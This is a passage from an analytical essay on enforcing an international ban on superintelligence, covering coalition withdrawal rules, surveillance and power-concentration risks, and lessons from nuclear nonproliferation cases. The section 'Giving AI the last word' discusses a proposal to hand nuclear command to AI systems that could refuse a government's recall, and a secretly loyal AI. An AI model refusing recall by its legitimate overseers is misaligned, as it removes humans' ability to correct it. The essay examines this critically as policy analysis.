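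Leaving would also require more of some countries than others. A country with few data centers and no chip industry would have little to give up, while South Korea would have to surrender or disable much of the equipment behind one of its main industries.

If China withdrew before any other country had joined the Executive Council, the United States would be the only member left. Its agreement alone would count as consensus, so it could amend any article and set limits for all remaining parties. The same would be true of China if the United States withdrew. One withdrawal could therefore give a single country formal control of the coalition, though other parties might then withdraw too.

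The procedure mainly restrains countries that intend to follow it. A country planning to race would have no reason to give a year's warning, since a large data center could pass the prohibited level within hours. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers, such as letting the United States and China install switches that could permanently disable each other's chip clusters. The switches would help against a sudden race, but either country could also use them in an unrelated dispute.

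### The plan's self-serving twin

The provisions for amendment and withdrawal do little good if the governments running the coalition decide to keep its power for themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong critique of *AI 2040* argued that they would always have reason to, because every plan that avoids disaster while sharing power has a nearly identical alternative that leaves the power with whoever carries it out. Those governments would do better for themselves by switching to the alternative. The commenter compared hoping they won't to hoping that one of several hostile superintelligences would side with humanity, since in both cases those with power can make a deal among themselves and shut everyone else out.

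A coalition could become a singleton if its members secretly worked together. Washington and Beijing could keep the inspections and the threat of strikes while starting a secret joint project to build superintelligence. Each would know what the other was doing, so neither would feel cheated. If they then governed the result together, they would in effect be a single agency. The commenter thought that only a decades-long shutdown of AI development could avoid concentrating power, but a shutdown could also concentrate power if everyone stopped except the enforcers.

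The claim that the selfish plan is always better seems too strong. Suppose sharing power is worth 100 to each government, while keeping it is worth 150 if the plan succeeds and nothing if someone exposes it and the deal collapses. The plan is worth trying only if its chance of success is above two in three. If each participating government independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret, two governments succeed 81 percent of the time, but four succeed only 66 percent. Adding members with a real role in the project can therefore make collusion less attractive, which is an argument against a council of two. However, if governments valued lasting control of the world at 1,000, any chance of success above 10 percent would be enough.

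Another commenter replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than one global dictator. Plan A's transparency rules might also help keep those countries democratic by making it harder for a leader to seize power with AI. This commenter accepted that advanced AI concentrates power by default and that this will be very hard to resist. The first commenter thought an alert public could in theory insist on the unselfish version, but was extremely pessimistic that voters would.

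### The dispute over surveillance

The commenter's example of a selfish twin was Plan A without its privacy rules. The critic who wrote the main post says the optical taps used to verify the deal would let governments read data-center traffic. In the scenario, nearly all business, engineering and politics would rely on AI, so a government could technically watch almost everything.

Plan A includes some "zero data retention", meaning that AI companies don't store what people ask. The critic says this would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while a weaker, probabilistic version would cover up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. If usage reached all three caps, about one chip in a million would have the full guarantee. The critic also objects that the plan has extensive measures to stop countries from abandoning the deal but does little to stop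 them from abandoning the privacy rules.

Alexander considers talk of a surveillance state badly exaggerated. On Astral Codex Ten, he compares the chip rules to American controls on drugs such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and admit inspectors, which is a nuisance but hasn't produced a dystopia. He expects the rules to move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. The plan can exempt consumer devices for now, because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. If production roughly doubled, though, governments might have to tax these devices or require chips that can't train AI.

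He adds that people already live with a lot of surveillance. Banks monitor ordinary payments, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities about a user who later killed eight people in Canada.

The Xanax comparison works better for the chips than for the information that passes through them. Drug inspectors count pills without listening to patients talk to their doctors, but a tap on a data center could pick up very similar conversations. Several people in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that governments can already demand stored chatbot conversations. But one commenter noted that the US government currently needs a good reason, or has to lie to a company about having one, while Plan A would give it access through the hardware. A later government could also repeal the privacy rules and leave the taps in place.

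Plan A is meant to limit this danger by giving more companies and countries access to advanced AI. It would ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, but require companies to publish their research so that others with enough hardware could build comparable systems. Alexander reports a forecast that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. People who distrusted one government could then choose an AI hosted elsewhere. One commenter thought that European governments would audit each other's access to a shared AI to protect their own secrets, and that private users could benefit too. The critic doubted that Europe would offer such protection to foreigners.

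Alexander supports Plan A but is less optimistic than its authors. He concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out the parts that spread it. This is close to the twin argument. One of the authors said Plan A would still work without the ban and with much more private use of AI. If so, it would be better to make those changes at the start, because a government that already had the access would be less willing to give it up.

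### Caplan's warning about a world without rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks rivalry between countries helps prevent lasting totalitarian rule (Econlib, 2005). A totalitarian government has to find successors who will preserve the system. Exposure to the outside world may weaken their commitment, but a government that isolates them risks falling behind freer rivals. Caplan therefore considers any movement toward world government the main political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem the main technological one.

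In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. In the book chapter the passage comes from, he raises the estimate to 25 percent if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1 percent if the number doesn't decrease. He acknowledges that these estimates involve guesswork, but warns that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could be creating a greater threat.

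A coalition led by the United States and China wouldn't reduce the number of countries, so Caplan's argument gives some reason to prefer it to a world authority. But the coalition could still weaken the competitive pressure his argument relies on. If every country has to observe the same AI limits, a closed society no longer has to fear that freer rivals will overtake it in AI. They could still overtake it in other fields, unless the coalition's controls spread to those too.

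An essay from the Cato Institute adds that people harmed by a world government's policies could not escape them by moving abroad. Researchers could not escape a worldwide AI ban that way either, but people who disliked their country's taxes or courts could still leave.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* stresses that a would-be totalitarian regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. The coalition's inspectors and chip controls would not be enough for that by themselves, but they would give such a regime a useful start if it took control of a leading member.

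### Giving AI the last word

Plan A's controls are meant to be temporary. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it. Their plan therefore ends around 2040 with a transfer of power that could be harder to reverse than anything in the MIRI draft.

Alexander describes this on Astral Codex Ten as handing the "sovereignty layer" of government, including the nuclear missiles, to fully aligned AI systems, while humans keep the "policy layer". He reasons that broken agreements and nuclear wars come from people behaving badly, so trustworthy AI systems should have the final say over both. This would also reduce the pressure to hurry, because people could wait if the systems said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe.

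An AI able to refuse a coup leader could also refuse a legitimate government that wanted its missiles back. If the government could overrule the AI, anyone who captured the government probably could too. Requiring several countries to approve any recall would help against a coup in one of them, but a single country that wanted to keep the arrangement might then be able to block a recall that all the others wanted.

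The transfer might also solve Caplan's problem of succession, because an AI doesn't have to grow old or lose faith in the system it protects. That would be a great advantage if the AI reliably protected free elections. But if someone had secretly made it loyal to a ruling group, people would lose the usual hope that the next generation of leaders will be less committed. Many governments would have agreed to the transfer, but if they had misjudged the AI, they might be no more able to undo it than to undo a pivotal act.

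### Narrow mandates and expiry dates

Giving a coalition less power at the start is one way to limit how much it can keep. Scher and colleagues suggest narrowly defined authority, shared control and transparency as safeguards. Their draft limits Protective Actions to stopping superintelligence and requires them to end once the threat is over.

But the boundaries of what is restricted could move. Scher and colleagues say their definition of AI may be too broad, and that it should clearly exclude harmless programs such as spellcheckers. They also expect that the restrictions may have to cover other approaches to AI if those begin to look dangerous. Each extension might be reasonable, but the council can approve all of them without asking anyone else. It would be safer to let the council reduce its own powers but require a vote of all parties to extend them. This would slow the response to a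 new danger, though the 30-day emergency changes could partly make up for the delay.

Expiry dates would make the agreement end unless its members chose to continue it. This guards against a government that would never vote to give up its powers, but the danger may outlast the agreement. New START expired in February 2026, although the weapons it limited were as dangerous as before. The Nobel Laureate Assembly's *Primer on Nuclear Declaration* had warned that this would leave the United States and Russia without an arms control treaty for the first time in decades.

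Suppose a ban has to last fifty years and comes up for renewal every ten. If the United States and China each have a 90 percent chance of agreeing to each renewal, and decide independently, the ban has a 43 percent chance of surviving all four renewals. Either country could also demand unrelated concessions in exchange for its vote.

A compromise would be to let some powers expire while the ban continued. For example, the power to track researchers might lapse every five years unless a majority of parties renewed it. This would work only for powers that the ban didn't need. If the inspections expired, no country would know whether the others were still obeying the limits, and each would have a reason to cheat first.

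A country that can leave the agreement quickly and keep its chips has a real choice about whether to stay, but it can also start racing to build prohibited AI as soon as it leaves. If it has to surrender its chips first, it is less dangerous, but it may stay in an agreement it considers unjust because leaving would ruin its industry. The coalition could let a country leave and keep its chips under inspection, which would help one that objected to the coalition's council or to a new restriction. It could not make the same offer to a country that rejected the limit on AI itself, because that country would be asking for permission to build what the coalition exists to prevent.

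## What past enforcement against weapons programs shows

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons since 1945. They have tried to stop each other's programs with an international authority, air raids, inspections, sanctions and invasion, with or without the UN Security Council's approval. These attempts can be compared by who authorized them, how other states responded, whether they stopped the program, and whether anyone could end the enforcement. Some of this evidence concerns authorization, but some shows only how much bombing can achieve.

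### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), presented to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, it offered to give them up if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage every plant able to produce dangerous amounts of bomb material, license and inspect other nuclear work, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Any dangerous plant held by a government would therefore be an obvious violation, much as a large undeclared chip cluster would be under the MIRI draft.

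Baruch wanted violators punished immediately and insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he thought that left too little time for a long debate.

On December 30, 1946, the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included the veto ban (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the report was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had the veto that the plan would have restricted. Moscow had good reason to keep that veto because most UN members then sided with Washington, so punishment by majority vote could easily have meant punishment by the United States and its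 friends.

The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. A telegram from Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, describes the Soviet counterproposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing stock. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have given up its program while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before it knew whether it could detect a secret Soviet program.

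A better draft of the Baruch Plan might not have won Soviet agreement. Soviet documents in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection in the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied on transparency rather than immediate punishment, but that approach also needed Soviet cooperation. The talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the commission dissolved in 1952. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a LessWrong post, describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as a much weaker successor.

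The Baruch Plan's failure can't show whether punishment without a veto would have worked, because nobody ever tried it. But it does show that near-unanimous support achieves little if the state closest to building the next bomb doesn't join. The MIRI draft handles this by giving the United States and China a veto each. That makes it easier for them to join, but it gives up the equal punishment that Baruch considered essential. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe draw the more hopeful lesson that radical schemes for international control can win broad support.

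### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Israel made the decision alone. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and had accepted IAEA inspections. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. But it imposed no sanctions, and Israel paid no compensation.

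Many people later cited the Osirak raid as proof that a well-timed strike can end a nuclear program. The political scientist Dan Reiter challenged the idea that the raid had succeeded. Duck of Minerva, an academic blog, contrasts his work with a claim it quotes that the raid halted Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions forever.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack on the Osirak reactor had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed. Ten years later, despite the program's gross inefficiency, Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

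According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, her evidence suggests that Iraq's earlier effort had been drifting, with inconsistent political support and a reactor poorly designed for a weapons program. After the raid, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

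Some of that increase might have come anyway, because Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980 and Iranian jets had already hit Osirak once, with little effect. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. Still, the raid replaced a site inspectors could visit with a program they didn't know about, so the reactor's destruction is a poor measure of the raid's success.

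This finding mainly reflects the effect of bombing rather than the lack of authorization. Saddam would probably have had the same reasons to hide a new program if the Security Council had approved the raid. A mandate could have helped by giving inspectors access to the rest of the country afterward, but Iraq accepted such access only after a much larger war.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

In November 1990, the Security Council authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which it had invaded in August. More than thirty countries joined the American-led coalition. Coalition aircraft also attacked Iraq's nuclear sites, but missed most of the program because nobody outside Iraq knew how large it was. American planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and UN inspectors later found about twenty.

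After the war, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and kept sanctions in place to make it comply. Inspectors could search the country and destroy what they found, and over the following years they dismantled what remained of the nuclear program.

Iraq's disarmament was a clear success and had broad authorization, but Iraq had also just lost a war, so the case doesn't show how much of the success came from the mandate and how much from the defeat. Both probably mattered. An undefeated Iraq could have refused inspectors more easily, and other countries would have had less reason to observe the sanctions if the United States alone had asked them to.

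Ending enforcement against Iraq was much harder than starting it. The UN Security Council had to agree that Iraq had disarmed before lifting the main sanctions, and the United States or Britain could veto that decision. American officials indicated that sanctions should last while Saddam Hussein remained in power, which gave him little reason to cooperate fully. Meanwhile, Iraqi civilians suffered severe shortages. Inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return for nearly four years.

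In November 2002, the Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply, and inspectors returned. By March 2003, they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and Britain could not win the Council's approval for war and invaded anyway. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, and they found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

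The earlier enforcement had therefore worked, but the governments responsible for it didn't believe so. Saddam added to their doubt by keeping Iran and everyone else guessing about his weapons. A coalition that shut down an AI project could have the same problem, because it is hard to prove that no research is continuing somewhere else. The Council members who refused to authorize the war were right about the nuclear program, whatever their motives. Their refusal supports requiring a vote before a strike, but the war went ahead without their approval, which shows that a vote can't restrain a state strong enough to ignore it.

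### North Korea's exit from the treaty

The United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear complex in 1994. It negotiated instead, partly because North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. The resulting deal froze plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice, on much the same grounds as the MIRI draft does. North Korea claimed it needed only one more day, because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended it just before the three months were over. The other parties never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear program until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

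The UN sanctions on North Korea's nuclear program had unanimous Security Council support, including from China and Russia, but they didn't stop the program. Broad agreement had come too late, and no member was willing to risk a war. Support later weakened, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

North Korea is a harder case for supporters of coalition enforcement than Iraq. The Security Council had the authority to act and the major powers agreed on the goal, but North Korea could do too much damage in return. The MIRI draft requires a state to give a year's notice and surrender its chips before leaving, which is a sensible response to North Korea's exit. These rules would help only if other states were prepared to act when a country ignored them.

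### Iran from the 2015 deal to December 2026

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its uranium enrichment and admit inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The main limits would last 10 to 15 years. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously.

The deal also prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to block the return of sanctions. If a participant formally complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. An AI coalition could copy this rule for ordinary members, but it would be harder to use against the United States or China, since neither would be likely to accept it for itself.

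The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the deal's limits. The other participants objected but could not penalize the United States. European companies stopped trading with Iran because they feared American sanctions, so Iran lost much of the deal's economic benefit. It began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021. The deal had wide support, but it stopped working mainly because its most powerful member withdrew.

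Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program on June 13, 2025. The United States joined on June 21 by bombing Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan. The legal forum Just Security calls this the first direct US military attack on the program. The day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, but neither the board nor the Security Council had authorized force. That September, Britain, France and Germany used a rule from the 2015 nuclear deal to restore UN sanctions, which Russia and China refused to recognize.

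A larger war followed on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel began a new series of strikes. The House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) says the strikes were aimed at regime change as well as Iran's nuclear and missile programs. The two countries justified the war partly as self-defense, according to Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran*. Some close allies were unconvinced. In *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), Starmer told Parliament that Britain had deliberately stayed out of the initial strikes and preferred a negotiated settlement.

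The two sides declared a conditional ceasefire in April, and the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the agency's head expected inspectors to return under the memorandum. By early November, talks had stalled, the two countries were still exchanging strikes, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News' *Tehran's 'finger on the trigger,' Ghalibaf says amid negotiations* (2026).

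*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating at the time. But inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since, and nobody outside Iran can account for its most highly enriched uranium. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R, 2026) puts the stock before the strikes at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which could yield up to ten bombs if enriched further. There is no verified evidence that Iran has moved closer to a bomb since the strikes, but inspectors can't rule it out.

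It is hard to see how enforcement against Iran will end, because each side wants the other to move first. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the US president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. A week later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressed Iran to let inspectors in. Iranian legislators have also been debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again* reported that in late November President Trump named Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, as the target of any further US strike.

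Yudkowsky and Soares cited the June 2025 strike as a precedent for limited enforcement, but it is less encouraging now that a war for regime change has followed within nine months. Iran's behavior suggests that the MIRI draft's limits on the aims and duration of a strike matter, if the target can believe them. A government that expects the next attack to try to overthrow it has little reason to show inspectors where its uranium is.

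Britain stayed out of the first strikes of 2026 but joined Washington in demanding inspections that November, which is evidence that acting without wide agreement lost the United States more support for its methods than for its goal. The missing uranium is a military and intelligence problem. A Security Council resolution would not have helped bombs destroy material that Iran might already have moved.

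### What happens across many attacks

The raid on Osirak is one of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks tended to delay the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse because the attackers often missed or did not know where the most important sites were. These results measure military success, and they don't show whether a raid works better when other states have approved it.

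One of the more successful raids had no public authorization. In 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria that North Korea had helped build. Few governments protested, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Israel did not acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's government to avoid retaliating. The MIRI draft's requirement that an attacker publish its reasons is good for accountability, but the Syrian case suggests that publicity can make it harder for a target to back down.

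In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied when states attack nuclear programs, using every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country had attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The prospect of international condemnation or military retaliation did not seem to deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

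A past violent conflict between the two countries strongly predicted an attack. The estimated coefficient was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Another team reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures. That confirms the calculation, but it can't show that past conflict causes attacks. Retaliation can still matter in particular cases, as it apparently did in North Korea.

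This study matters for authorization because, if condemnation rarely deters a frightened government, a rule that only condemns unauthorized strikes won't prevent many of them. The study also suggests that states choose targets partly out of hostility. An enforcer may be quicker to see a threat in an enemy's data center than in a friend's, which is a reason to have less hostile governments check its evidence.

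The peacetime raids that delayed a program came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law offers the least justification for an attack. But states may prefer to wait. In Bas and Coe's formal model, one state watches another's nuclear program but can't see it clearly. Without a deal, the watching state holds off until a bomb seems imminent. It sometimes waits too long, and it sometimes attacks a program that was less advanced than it thought.

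A coalition could reduce this tension by agreeing on a limit in advance. Its members would then have a rule to justify enforcement before an emergency, at least against a party that had accepted the limit.

### One superpower, two, or nearly everyone

The NPT has been in force since 1970, far longer than any of the wartime alliances MIRI cites. Only four countries now have nuclear weapons besides the five the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. Knowing what has held the treaty together is therefore useful.

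*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took both superpower pressure and wide consent. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and were willing to forgo nuclear weapons if others did. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and the United States and the Soviet Union had to coerce them. The superpowers could manage this only because there were few holdouts.

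A simple example shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose that coercing one state takes 10 units of resources, and that each superpower would commit up to 100 units to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. One superpower could then coerce ten states, and two together could coerce twenty. One would be enough if 5 percent of 190 states held out, but even two would be far too few if half did, because they would have to coerce 95 states.

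Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers also needed to cooperate so that neither could exploit the other. The United States would have weakened its own side if it had kept the bomb from its allies while the Soviet Union armed its own. An AI agreement would have the same problem if the United States restrained companies in friendly countries while China did not. In 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States about an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa, and pressure from several governments seems to have prevented the test. South Africa built a few bombs anyway but later dismantled them.

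The two political scientists tested their theory with a formal model, archival documents, and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the NPT. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies.

Historians have questioned parts of this account. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), Leopoldo Nuti disputes the claim that the superpowers began to cooperate because newly nuclear allies, France and China, had become difficult. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the superpowers' new ability to devastate each other. If he is right, two AI powers might cooperate only once both feel vulnerable, and a large American lead could make an agreement less likely.

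Other goals also sometimes took priority over nonproliferation. Hal Brands, another reviewer, quotes Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, saying that the United States would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear program "for the time being". As Kaplow (2015) points out, states have nearly always enforced the NPT at their own discretion, which is one reason some violators are punished and others aren't. An AI coalition that let each great power protect its friends would probably enforce its limits unevenly too.

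The years after the Soviet collapse are a partial test of whether two superpowers were necessary, and they provide some of the best evidence in favor of a hegemon. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the end of the Cold War greatly strengthened the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Holdouts had fewer opportunities to evade pressure under a single dominant power than when there were two superpowers. By the time the parties extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995, France, China, South Africa and Ukraine had all joined.

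But a dominant United States did not stop India and Pakistan from testing bombs in 1998 or North Korea from leaving the treaty in 2003, and it abandoned the Iran deal in 2018. In her forum review of Coe and Vaynman's article, Julia Macdonald wondered whether one country would keep paying for such costly enforcement, and whether China would want to help. Bell et al. (2023) think that the foundations of American influence are already eroding, and that Washington will therefore have to offer more for each deal and will find deals harder to uphold.

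Nuclear enforcement has worked, though imperfectly, under two rival powers and under one dominant power. The record therefore doesn't show that lasting enforcement needs a single hegemon, as hegemonic stability theory would predict. In both periods, most countries were willing to comply and at least one great power was willing to coerce the rest. In no period did broad consent work without a great power's backing.

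### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

These cases are few and not independent. The same Iraqi government appears in two of them, and Israel or the United States carried out every peacetime raid discussed here. Attackers also tend to choose targets that can't do them much harm. Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons when their reactors were bombed, and nobody bombed North Korea's reactor. Even a perfect record against weak states would be weak evidence about whether a limit could be enforced on China or the United States.

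Studies of failed programs can also underestimate the effect of enforcement, because a state that is deterred may never start one. Suppose forty states want the bomb, the prospect of punishment keeps thirty from trying, and enforcement stops four of the ten that start a program. Someone who looked only at the programs would see a 40 percent success rate, although enforcement kept 34 of the forty states from getting the bomb. But if the thirty had stayed out for other reasons, enforcement would have stopped only four. Historians can sometimes learn from government archives why a state stayed out, but many of those archives remain closed.

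Chips being used for training are harder to hide than enriched uranium. Uranium can sit unnoticed in a tunnel for decades, and Iran's entire missing stock would fit in a few trucks. Chips are useful for training only when they are running, and 20,000 H100s with their cooling would draw almost 30 megawatts. But a country can do without enriching uranium much more easily than without advanced computing, so more governments might resist strict controls on chips.

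The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb depends mostly on physics, and the IAEA uses a planning figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A safe limit on computing power, by contrast, has to keep falling as algorithms improve. Bombing may also be less effective once an AI has been trained, because its developer can copy it onto other machines before the strike, which is impossible with a stock of uranium.

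The world had also seen what atomic bombs do before governments tried to control them. BlueDot Impact warns in *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* that future technologies may not cause such visible harm in advance. Without an AI equivalent of Hiroshima, fewer states might comply voluntarily, and Coe and Vaynman's account suggests that enforcement would then be too expensive.

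Finally, nuclear enforcement can fail several times without causing a catastrophe. The United States could not stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building bombs, but it pressed them to keep their weapons hidden and not to test them. Brands considers this a partial success. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a coalition could not accept a similar outcome, because a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe even if the country that built it kept it secret.
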